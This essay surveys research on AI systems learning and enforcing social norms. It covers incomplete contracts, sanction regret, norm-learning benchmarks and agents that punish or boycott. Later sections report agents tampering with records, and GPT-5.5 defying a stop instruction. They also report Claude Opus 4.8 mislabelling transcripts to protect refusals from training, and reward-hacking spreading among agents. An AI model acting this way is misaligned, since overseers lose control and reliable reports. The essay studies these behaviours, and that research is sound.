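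Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to reach unconventional conclusions when it reasons about ethics, but sets a very strong default that its actions stay conventional and predictable. Above all, Claude should respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and torture. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with these norms, it should suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong.

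Another reason for following shared norms, besides keeping the peace, is to guard against clever arguments with hidden mistakes. Leibo and colleagues have a similar worry about long chains of abstract reasoning, where a small difference in a premise can completely change the conclusion and errors are hard to find. This safeguard only requires that a rule nearly everyone accepts be more reliable than one system's new argument against it, not that norms have any authority of their own. That is plausible for the rule against torture, but the same reasoning gives little support to a local dress code. The safeguard would also have failed in societies where nearly everyone who had a say accepted slavery.

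OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now starts from faithfulness to what human beings intend. Models should serve what people value and normally treat a person's instructions as the best evidence of what that is, within firm limits and under human oversight. Prevailing norms are not the basic standard. If a user asks for help planning a wedding that the neighbours will consider improper, the request is evidence of what the user values, and the neighbours' disapproval alone seems a weak reason to refuse.

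Both documents leave the company in charge of the limits. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that Constitutional AI, crowdsourced moral judgements and training on people's ratings all fail to give a model's answers political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree. The objection has little force against a rule that forbids helping a murderer, because hardly anyone could reasonably object to that rule, but it is much stronger when a model takes a side on abortion or assisted dying. Following prevailing norms doesn't easily solve that problem, since a country may have two conflicting norms on such questions.

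## How could an AI system find out which norms prevail?

Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that no list of a country's laws and customs could be long enough to cover its prevailing norms, so training an AI system to obey such a list would leave the same gaps as an ordinary contract.

### Why a list of norms runs out

Suppose a buyer promises a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither of them thinks the farmer must deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract doesn't include these exceptions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to show how much even a simple contract leaves out. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible situation. People can't foresee every situation, and writing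 down even the ones they can foresee would cost too much. Courts can't check some of the facts that matter. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later or trust a judge to fill them.

An AI designer's instructions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss an imaginary robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract mentioned only the boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows that people consider avoiding breakages an unwritten term of the job, and that anyone who ignores it may have to pay for the damage or look for other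 work.

Adding a rule about vases wouldn't help for long. If the boxes contain equipment that badly injured patients need at once, nobody will care about the vase, but if the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want the machine to predict how the community would react, as the worker does. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right score for each.

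A longer list can even do harm, because rewarding the norms that are easy to write down can weaken the ones that aren't. Teachers who are paid by their students' test results may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for arriving quickly may stop making room for other drivers.

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell add that laws have gaps too, because they have to be general. Laws and customs also change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an AI moderator that rigidly enforces a rule against slurs and bans members of a minority who have reclaimed one. *Hatevolution* (2025) presents evidence that fixed tests of hate-speech detection become unreliable as language changes. In the 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield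 concluded that static documents such as constitutions are not enough.

These arguments show that a list can't be a system's only guidance, but it could still be useful. A rule against torture needs little updating, and following it is safer than predicting whether the neighbours would object. The arguments are much stronger for the many small questions about manners, timing and fair dealing that a list would miss or get wrong.

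### Learning which town you are in

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe the task mathematically. A *classification scheme*, *C*, labels each action in each situation as permissible or impermissible. A *sanctioning scheme*, σ (sigma), gives the probability of each response a member might make to a violation, such as criticising the offender or refusing to trade. A pattern of behaviour for the whole group, π\*, is a *C–σ sanctioning equilibrium* if violations trigger these sanctions and no member could expect to do better by changing their own behaviour alone.

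Suppose an AI agent buys flour for a bakery chain with shops in many towns. In half of the towns, people consider it a breach to cancel an order on the morning of delivery, and there is an 80% chance that other millers will turn away a buyer who does so. In the other towns nobody minds, but there is still a 10% chance that millers will turn the buyer away for an unrelated reason. Cancelling saves the agent 10, and being turned away costs it 30.

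The agent arrives in a new town and assigns a 50% probability to cancelling being a breach there. It then watches what happens to a rival who cancels. If the millers turn the rival away, the probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If they serve the rival as usual, it falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. An agent that puts the probability at *p* loses 3 + 21*p* on average by cancelling, so cancelling is worthwhile only if *p* is below one third. The agent should therefore cancel only if it saw the millers serve the rival.

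Hadfield and her co-authors call this kind of problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent must act while still learning about its environment, and its reward includes both material gains and expected sanctions. They call an agent *ε-competent* (epsilon-competent) if it does at most a small amount ε worse than an agent that already knows the norms of every place. The table gives the results for one occasion when the agent would like to cancel.

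| Agent | Average in towns where cancelling is a breach | Average in other towns | Overall average | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows each town's norm | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Watches one rival first | −2.8 | 6.3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Never cancels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Always cancels | −14 | 7 | −3.5 | 7 |

An agent that watches one rival has half the shortfall of the cautious agent that never cancels, and watching more rivals would reduce it further. But if no rival ever cancels, the agent may be able to learn the norm only by breaking it. Hadfield and her co-authors acknowledge that this limits how competent any agent can be. The score also depends on the mix of towns. If every town considered cancelling a breach, the agent that never cancels would have no shortfall, even though it had learned nothing.

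### Competent but not compliant

Now suppose the agent discovers that it can cancel orders under a false company name. In towns where cancelling is a breach, the millers trace the order to the bakeries and turn them away only 20% of the time. The average loss is now 6, less than the 10 that the agent saves. A competent agent will therefore cancel under the false name, because its competence depends only on its score after penalties, and refusing to cheat would lower that score.

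Hadfield and her co-authors therefore propose a separate measure of *normative compliance*, which is keeping to a group's classifications even when a breach would go unpunished. An agent's *sanction regret* is the number of punishable actions it takes beyond those in the equilibrium pattern, with later actions counting for less. If our agent cancels under a false name in three successive months, and each month counts 90% as much as the one before, its sanction regret is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71, whether or not anybody finds out. Hadfield and her co-authors compare this to Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, a fair and well-informed observer whom people imagine judging their conduct. According to Smith, a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, not just being blamed.

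The norm was an equilibrium among the town's usual buyers, because the sanctions were strong enough that none of them could gain by breaching it alone. The agent can profit from a breach because it can invent companies at no cost, and the sanctions are too weak to deter a buyer that can do that. If AI systems are good at finding such gaps in sanctions, competence alone will be a poor guide to whether people can trust them.

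Sanction regret has problems of its own. It counts every punishable action equally, so a developer who tried only to minimise it would give silly rules, such as one about the colour of a sash, the same weight as important ones, such as a ban on selling poisoned flour. It also measures agreement with the group's classifications, whatever they are. If the common logic lets millers cheat Carla, the baker whose help nobody needs, an agent that cheats her has no sanction regret, though Smith's spectator would surely object. Calculating the measure also requires already knowing what the group classifies as punishable.

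### Institutions that an agent could consult

The flour-buying agent's job would be easier if it could ask what the local norm was. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want to build institutions that would let agents do this quickly and in large numbers, partly by adapting existing ones.

Certificate authorities confirm that a website belongs to whoever claims to run it. They could also certify that an AI agent meets certain standards, such as obeying the law, and withdraw the certificate if it stopped meeting them. They would need new methods, because they don't currently check how a system behaves. Someone would also have to confirm that the agent doing business is the same one that passed the tests. Reputation networks, like the ratings on shopping sites, could record each agent's past dealings, so that others could avoid an agent that kept breaking its contracts.

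Certificates and ratings help an agent decide whom to deal with, but they don't tell it what to do in a doubtful case. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. For cases like this, Hadfield and her co-authors propose *model specification institutions*, which would work roughly as follows:

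1. A citizens' assembly, expert panel, jury or oversight board writes a document that sets the standards. It might say that agents must not give in to political pressure when they choose suppliers.
2. The institution produces examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, along with a reward model, which is a program that scores behaviour. Developers can use both to train their agents.
3. If an agent meets a case that the document doesn't settle, it sends the institution a query while it is working. Either a human jury answers, or a program predicts what the jury would say. The institution regularly puts real cases to a jury to keep the predictions accurate.

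The document would probably settle the case of the supplier who opposed the politician. But if the politician instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent might need to check whether a court had confirmed the accusation, or whether the labour rules were in dispute.

Hadfield and her co-authors insist that AI developers should not choose the members of these institutions. Companies have gathered "democratic" input for their models, but they chose the participants themselves. Under the proposal, a democratic procedure would determine how to choose the members, much as the law determines how courts choose judges and juries.

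This works best for an institution that a city or state sets up. But Hadfield and her co-authors also imagine a retailers' association that runs one for its members, with each retailer free to stay out. Suppliers would also have to live with its rulings, and they might have no vote. The proposal allows a political community to pass a law to protect them, but that helps only people with enough political influence to get the law passed.

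### What AI systems have learned so far

If there are several such institutions, an agent has to work out which one people follow. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, tested this with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A newcomer joined an imaginary farming village called Skymeadow, where one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers followed fixed rules about what to harvest and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong fruit.

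Some newcomers had an extra component, a *normative module*, which repeatedly predicted whether the community would criticise a possible action and whether a particular chieftain would. The module gave more weight to chieftains whose rulings matched the community's reactions. When the villagers all followed one of several chieftains, newcomers with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while newcomers without it often failed to settle on that fruit. When the villagers all ignored the only chieftain, newcomers with the module learned to do the same, provided there were enough villagers to learn from. Newcomers without it kept obeying the chieftain, even though the villagers criticised them for it.

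The villagers' criticism was explicit, which helped. They might tell a newcomer exactly which fruit the community was supposed to harvest, or complain that someone had disobeyed a particular chieftain. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, models shared their reasoning only with those that followed an unstated rule, and a newcomer that broke the rule received only the words "No response." The 48 rules were arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", so that no model could have learned them in training.

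Models that could only look back over their last ten debates hardly ever followed the rule, even leading models such as Claude Sonnet. Adding a normative module helped considerably, but how much varied with the rule and the model running the module. The modules that followed the rule best also tended to copy more of the other members' pointless habits. Modules that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied fewer of these habits, but still copied some. One module correctly identified a symbol that messages had to contain, but its description of the norm also included another symbol and two words that nobody required. In the version that limited answers to 200 words, even the strongest model's scores fell by more than half.

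*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested a more familiar situation. A model read a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with practical questions instead of sympathy, and then wrote the next message. There were 38 chats, and a model passed a chat if at least two of its three attempts followed the norm. In another version, the instructions included a note that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

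| Model | Chats passed with no hint | Chats passed with the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

The scores without the hint are low partly because Winiarek and colleagues kept only chats in which a typical assistant's reply would break the norm. The top two models' big gains with the hint are more informative. These models could evidently recognise the norm and follow it, but often didn't look for one without the hint. A developer could fix much of that by adding a sentence to the instructions. The exact scores are less certain, because there were only 38 chats and a Gemini model did the marking. When Winiarek and colleagues checked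 100 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with 85 and found it too strict in most of the others. Marking by a Claude model gave the same overall pattern.

Adapting to a chat is different from knowing that opinion across a whole country has changed. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) used international surveys from 1985 to 2022 to build 10,360 pairs of results, each pair covering the same question asked in the same country in two different years. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. Six language models had to predict how answers were distributed in each year.

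The models were often accurate about one of the years, but they underestimated the change. In 80–87% of cases where opinion had clearly moved, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same year's results. When the question didn't mention a year, the prediction was closest to the newest survey only 46–48% of the time. Naming a year made predictions worse about as often as it made them better. On questions about democracy, the models predicted both years well in 71% of cases where opinion was stable, but in only 17% where it had shifted a lot.

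This is good evidence against relying on a model's memory for current attitudes. It is less worrying if the system can look up the latest survey and detects when it needs to.

### Behaviour, approval and punishment

These tests use different evidence of what the norm is. Saha and colleagues use survey answers, Winiarek and colleagues use how chat members behave, and Wynn and colleagues use what gets a newcomer shut out. A system that does well on one test could do badly on another. In Winiarek and colleagues' chats, two or three examples of a pattern were enough to make it the norm, and a model that copied the pattern passed. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, copying whatever the others did was the mistake.

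The three kinds of evidence can conflict in ordinary life as well. Suppose the speed limit on a road is 50 km/h. Most drivers go at 55 and honk at anyone who keeps to 50, but the police don't fine anyone going slower than 60. In a survey, most residents say that people should keep to the limit. A self-driving car that followed the survey would go at 50 and get honked at. One that copied other drivers would go at 55, and one designed only to avoid fines might go at 59. If a prevailing norm is one that people both follow and enforce, the norm is probably "about 55", though many residents would deny it.

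Behaviour is usually the easiest evidence to collect. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer norms from what a group does, without seeing any punishment. But people also act alike out of habit or because they like the same thing. Everyone in an office may drink coffee even though nobody would mind if a colleague drank tea. Behaviour is better evidence of a norm when people give up something they want. If hungry office workers leave a cake alone until the manager arrives, there is probably a norm against starting early. But an observer has to know they are hungry to notice that they are giving something up.

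Asking people avoids that difficulty, but they may describe a rule that they don't follow, like the Moldovans who agree that one mustn't urinate in swimming pools. They may also hide their real opinion of a norm because they think everyone else supports it. And a survey of a whole country can miss differences between groups within it.

Punishment seems the most direct evidence that a group enforces a norm. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gave agents a shared record of every punishment in their group. Each agent learned to predict from the record what the others would punish, and received a bonus for punishing the same things. In one game, the agents could plant red, green or blue berries, which grew faster if one colour dominated. Half of the agents got twice as much from red berries as from the other colours, and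 half got twice as much from green. With the shared record, the groups were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more on average. But in some groups the early punishments happened to favour blue, which was nobody's favourite. Those groups settled on blue, so their agents had correctly learned a prevailing norm that was bad for all of them.

In a second game, agents that saw only the punishments near them did worse than agents with the full record, but better than agents that didn't learn from punishments at all. An AI system in a real community is also likely to miss some punishments, because people often criticise each other in private or just stop calling.

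Even a complete record of punishments needs interpretation. Vinitsky and colleagues told their agents which actions counted as punishments, but in real life a driver may honk as a rebuke or as a warning. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* treats a sanction's meaning as itself a convention that newcomers have to learn. People also hurt each other for reasons unrelated to norms, and the agents in the berry game sometimes attacked others just to reach the berries first.

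A norm that works well leaves little evidence of itself, since nobody gets punished for something nobody does. When Vinitsky and colleagues let their agents keep learning from new punishments throughout the second game, the groups did well at first and then got much worse. One possible reason is that once a behaviour had disappeared, the agents forgot that they should punish it, and it came back. The researchers solved the problem by stopping that part of the learning after a fixed time. But an agent that stops learning can't notice when the norm changes, so this wouldn't work for a system that has to keep up with a real community.

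A system can reduce these problems by combining the three kinds of evidence, and by asking someone when the evidence conflicts. It will still have to decide how much weight to give each kind, and this affects whose views count. A survey can count everyone equally. Behaviour tells us less about the views of people who can't act as they would like, and punishment mostly reflects the views of those with the power to punish. For example, an AI system that learned the norms of ancient Athens from its punishments would have learned very little about what slaves thought of those norms.

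## Should AI systems enforce norms as well as follow them?

An AI system can learn a norm from punishments only while someone still punishes violations. Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors worry that AI agents could end much of that punishment. A company can refuse to deal with suppliers that ignore contracts or court orders, and the risk of losing customers gives suppliers a reason to comply. If AI agents take over the buying and consider only price and quality, suppliers lose that reason, even if no agent breaks a rule. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore want agents to help punish violations as well as avoid committing them.

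### When an agent replaces a baker

The two bakers, Anna and Ben, show how this would happen. Cheating one of them gains the miller 5.50, and each boycotter costs the miller 4.05, so only a boycott by both bakers deters cheating. Now Ben hands his buying to an agent that always takes the cheapest good flour. The agent pays on time and breaks no rules, but it won't join Anna's boycott, so the miller can profit from cheating her.

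In a larger market, people let most breaches go. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, 314 people in Quebec read about breaches such as swearing in a children's daycare and chose how they would react. They chose to do nothing 73% of the time, to speak badly of the offender to someone else 12%, to make a derogatory remark 10%, and to avoid the offender in future 5%. So suppose ten bakers buy from the miller and each has only a 20% chance of joining a boycott.

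| Bakers replaced by agents that never boycott | Average number of boycotters | Miller's average loss | Does cheating for 5.50 pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.10 | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.67 | No |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.86 | Yes |

The first three agents make no visible difference, but with the fourth, the miller stops being honest. The agents could prevent this by joining one boycott in five, as the bakers did. The argument gives agents a good reason to replace the punishment that people would have supplied, but it doesn't justify punishing every breach they notice.

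Ben could also tell his agent which millers to avoid. That would keep the decision with a person, and is probably the best solution for a single baker. It works less well for a company whose agents make thousands of purchases a day, because the people there may never hear about the breach.

### Choosing suppliers for a retailer

Hadfield and her co-authors describe five situations that an agent might face when choosing suppliers for a retailer. They vary the details of each and leave most of the questions open.

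A company might consider dropping a long-standing supplier over the issue of unpaid taxes. If a court has found the supplier guilty, dropping it looks like ordinary support for the law, although an appeal might still reverse the ruling. If many people on social media merely accuse the supplier, dropping it would punish it for being unpopular. If the supplier has only expressed support for people who refuse to pay taxes, dropping it would punish political speech.

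The retailer itself may be in the wrong. Suppose a supplier has won a small claims case over the retailer's unpaid bills and wants the money before it delivers anything else. An agent that serves only the retailer's business interests will pay if the retailer depends on this supplier, but may stall if the supplier depends on the retailer. An agent that supports the law would pay in either case, or press the retailer to. Enforcement here means acting against the short-term interest of the agent's employer, so a developer may find such an agent hard to sell.

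The politician who wants the retailer to drop an opponent is an easier case, because the agent upholds the norm simply by refusing. Hadfield and her co-authors think democracy depends partly on private companies refusing such requests, and on each company expecting others to approve when it refuses. Bribery is also a fairly easy case. If a supplier with a record of late deliveries offers to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet, hardly anyone would object if the agent refused and bought elsewhere.

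Slurs are a harder case. Suppose a salesperson for a possible new supplier sends emails that insult a racial group. One community may want agents to avoid the supplier because the emails suggest that it doesn't respect anti-discrimination law. Another may think a salesperson's opinions are irrelevant to business. A third may want agents to reject any supplier whose staff make personal attacks, whether on a racial group or a political party. An agent that applied one of these policies everywhere would be taking sides in a disagreement between communities.

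Hadfield and her co-authors don't want agents to behave like citizens with political views. Agents shouldn't, for example, press trading partners to abandon a political party or enforce partisan norms that lack broad support or a basis in law. Unless a community settles the matter by law, each retailer can choose its own policy, perhaps through a model specification institution. A supplier that one large retailer drops over an email can look for other customers, but if most retailers subscribe to the same institution, the supplier may have none left, even though no legislature voted to ban it.

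### Refusing to help, and reporting

A critic may object that an AI agent has no standing to punish anyone. This objection is weak when the agent declines to buy something for the retailer, because the retailer is free, within the law, to buy from whomever it likes. It is much stronger when an agent acts against the person it works for.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a laptop belonging to Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing down his company. The files suggest that he has paid himself $35,000 and is hiding this from investors. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent the investors a notice containing his misleading figure and later rewrote the record of the payment. In another, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence and passed it to the company's lawyer. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but it still warned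 the investors not to rely on the notice.

Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused further help, because a warning can't be taken back, the agent used private information, and it might have been wrong about Marcus. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec that summer barred models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should raise concerns or decline. These rules are closer to Hadfield's proposal than they look. Refusing to help Marcus already makes his fraud harder, just as refusing to buy from a miller who cheats makes his cheating costlier. But the rules forbid using Marcus's own files and accounts against him.

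Refusal doesn't stop Marcus from finishing the job himself. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems inside companies will often have access to evidence of misconduct, because they read files and internal messages. It concedes that models' current reporting is undesirable, but notes that nobody has yet trained them to report well, for example by matching the strength of a report to the strength of the evidence.

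Developers must also worry about the opposite failure. In the Marcus scenario, Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model tampered with company records in 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These counts don't rank the models in general, because the researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario to produce them. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) likewise describes agents that cover up fraud and violent crime when a company's goals conflict with ethical norms. It also criticises an earlier evaluation, which tested whether models would secretly report crimes to the authorities, for never specifying whether they should.

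People who report wrongdoing risk retaliation, and that risk tends to make their reports more credible. Beri (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, found that whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57–67% of cases, and that at least 87% of them had acted for apparently moral reasons. Fear of retaliation must silence many people who are right, but someone who risks a career to report a fraud has usually taken care to be sure of it. An AI agent has no career to risk, so investigators who receive a thousand reports from agents will need another way to tell which to take seriously.

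An agent that may report what it sees can also be used for surveillance, and not only by its owner. An employer might ask it to look for disloyal staff, or a government might ask it to look for dissidents. Anthropic's models refuse most surveillance tasks in the company's own tests, but *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) found that simple changes to the prompt could bring the behaviour back in frontier models. People who expect their tools to inform on them may also stop writing things down, even innocent things. This is a strong reason to limit agents to what they learn in the course of their work, and to have them raise concerns with the people they work for unless a law or an agreed procedure provides otherwise.

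### One mistake, fifty lost customers

Human buyers make mistakes too, but they make different ones from each other. Suppose 10,000 honest suppliers each sell to fifty retailers, and each retailer wrongly rejects 1% of them. If the retailers judge independently, only one or two suppliers will lose five or more customers. If all fifty retailers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the error rate is still 1%, but 100 suppliers will lose every customer they have and go out of business.

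Adding another AI system to check the accusations may not help much. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reviewed the work of a chain of other agents. Its instructions said that there might be no fault, and that reporting none would then be correct. The auditor named a culprit 62.6% of the time when nothing was wrong but an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, and only 40.4% of the time when there was a real defect. It mostly repeated earlier accusations and almost never made a new one.

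A model may also misclassify an act because of the penalty that would follow. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 learned that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the label would have the opposite effect, its error rate was 3.3%. With the original effect restored but a stricter definition of non-compliance, it gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. The transcripts concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as important, so the error rates would probably be lower in a dispute over late flour. But boycotts depend on everyone knowing what counts as a breach, so Anna can't rely on an agent whose verdict depends on the penalty.

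### How language models punish

Psychologists study third-party punishment with a simple game. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave it to 1,159 adults and 4,068 agents built on four language models. One player divides 30 points between themselves and someone else. An observer with 10 points can then give up as many as 9, depending on the round, to wipe out everything the divider kept.

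People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as punishing became more expensive. Overall, the models punished far more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high. The price of punishing affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Asking the models to report their emotions first made them punish even more.

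These models are old, and the two that reasoned before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people, so current models may well do better. The game also offered no mild penalty, such as a complaint. Still, an enforcer that treats a two-point difference much like a ten-point one is a poor substitute for villagers who let small things pass. How much an AI enforcer punishes also depends on which model a company buys. In a similar experiment, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness almost regardless of what it had to give up, while Qwen-2.5 seldom punished at all.

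Heavy punishment might be worthwhile if it made everyone behave better, as it does in some experiments with people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with groups of four agents. In each of ten rounds, every agent received 20 points and could put some into a common fund. Each point in the fund gave every member 0.4 points, so contributing a point returned 1.6 points to the group but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off. In one version, agents could then give up 1 point to take 3 away from another member.

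In human groups, the option to punish raises contributions. Bin Tareaf could compare contributions with and without that option for nine models, and in four of them the option lowered final contributions, by as much as 53% of what the agents could give. The models that spent most on punishment generally saw the largest falls. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. All of these were open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems. But it shows that adding punishers to a group doesn't automatically support the group's norms.

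### Should agents object to bare heads?

By seeing who enforces silly rules, people can learn, with little at stake, who would also act against a serious breach. If AI agents start enforcing these rules, Anna may learn less from that enforcement than she thinks.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, belonging to a group is worthwhile if more than half of the bystanders enforce the important rules. Suppose half of the bystanders she meets are AI agents, and 60% of the human bystanders are punishers. The table extends the model to four kinds of agent.

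| What the agents enforce | Share of bystanders who object under silly rules | Share who act under important rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silly and important rules | 80% | 80% |
| Silly rules only | 80% | 30% |
| Important rules only | 30% | 80% |
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |

Agents that enforce only silly rules are the most dangerous. Anna sees many people and machines objecting to bare heads, concludes that the village enforces its other rules too, and gets cheated. A developer could easily build such an agent by accident, since refusing a good price from a dishonest miller costs money and reminding someone about a hat doesn't. If the agents enforce only important rules, Anna sees little enforcement and may leave a group that works well.

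Agents that enforce everything keep the two columns equal, but they can hide a change in how many people punish. If the share of human bystanders who punish fell from 60% to 20%, the objections Anna sees would fall only from 80% to 60%. She would still be safe, because the agents really would act, but the village would now depend on them.

A simpler solution is for an agent's owner to publish which breaches the agent will act on, so nobody has to infer this from its remarks about hats. Anna can then ignore the agents when she watches how people treat silly rules, provided she can tell which bystanders are agents. This is easy in a village market but much harder online.

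People can also learn about someone's character from whether they punish others. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated a human experiment on this with simulated people. Players entrusted 22% more money to someone who had paid to punish selfishness, and the punishers did return more. Punishment fell by 16% when nobody was watching, which suggests that some of it was for show. If Ben's agent objects to every bare head automatically, people can't learn from its objections whether Ben can be trusted.

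Another reason for restraint is the effect of enforcement on the people who have to obey. Many petty rules are bearable only because others usually overlook violations. Agents don't get tired or embarrassed, so they could enforce a dress code on every street with almost no effort, and a woman who now goes bareheaded on quiet days would no longer be able to. It seems best for agents to follow silly rules when doing so is easy and harmless, and to leave enforcement to people.

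### How few can change a convention

An agent that takes part in a group also helps determine the group's norm. If enough agents behave alike, they may change the convention they were supposed to follow.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many people it takes to change an established convention. They divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added a committed minority, who always used a different name whatever their partners did.

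In the five groups where this minority made up 21% or less, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25–31%, most of the other members adopted the new name, and usually nearly all did. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

A minority can change a group's convention because people judge by recent experience. Suppose you use whichever name was more common among your last twelve partners. If 15% of the group uses the new name, the chance that most of those twelve used it is about 0.07%. If 25% uses it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly twenty times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a few people who switch early can start a rapid change.

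Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. Nobody in their groups was attached to the old name, and people may resist more when a convention matters to them. In their model, however, a bias towards the old convention raises the threshold only slightly.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar test on language models. Groups of agents, usually 24, chose between letters and scored points for matching. They formed conventions as people do, but the share of agents committed to an alternative that was needed to overturn a convention varied widely. It was 2% for one convention among Llama-3-70B agents, or one agent in a group of 48, and 67% for another among Llama-2-70B agents. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned one of their conventions without any committed agents.

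Some conventions were weak because the agents shared a bias that a developer testing a single agent would have missed. Offered Q or M with no history, a Llama-3.1 agent chose each about half the time. But an agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, this difference pushed whole groups towards M.

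Bin Tareaf repeated the test with newer open models. The smallest minority that overturned a convention in at least half the runs ranged from 20% to more than 40%. Agents agreed quickly in part because they preferred the same names and saw them in the same order. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, agents running on seven of the eight models still agreed every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

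No experiment here mixed people with AI agents, so the thresholds don't carry over directly. But a model that always does things one way is a committed minority in the sense Centola and colleagues used, and a popular model could easily handle a quarter of the transactions in a market. If it always used one form of contract, human traders might adopt that form to match it. That may be harmless, but uniformity would matter more if the agents were all slightly too quick to boycott, because other agents that learn from punishments would then mistake the stricter standard for the local norm.

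### When a teammate's cheat passes

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how fast a bad example can spread among agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna.

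When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast partly reflects how the teams worked. They had also read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. The honest teams may also have had problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid made a fairer comparison in an experiment that controlled the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

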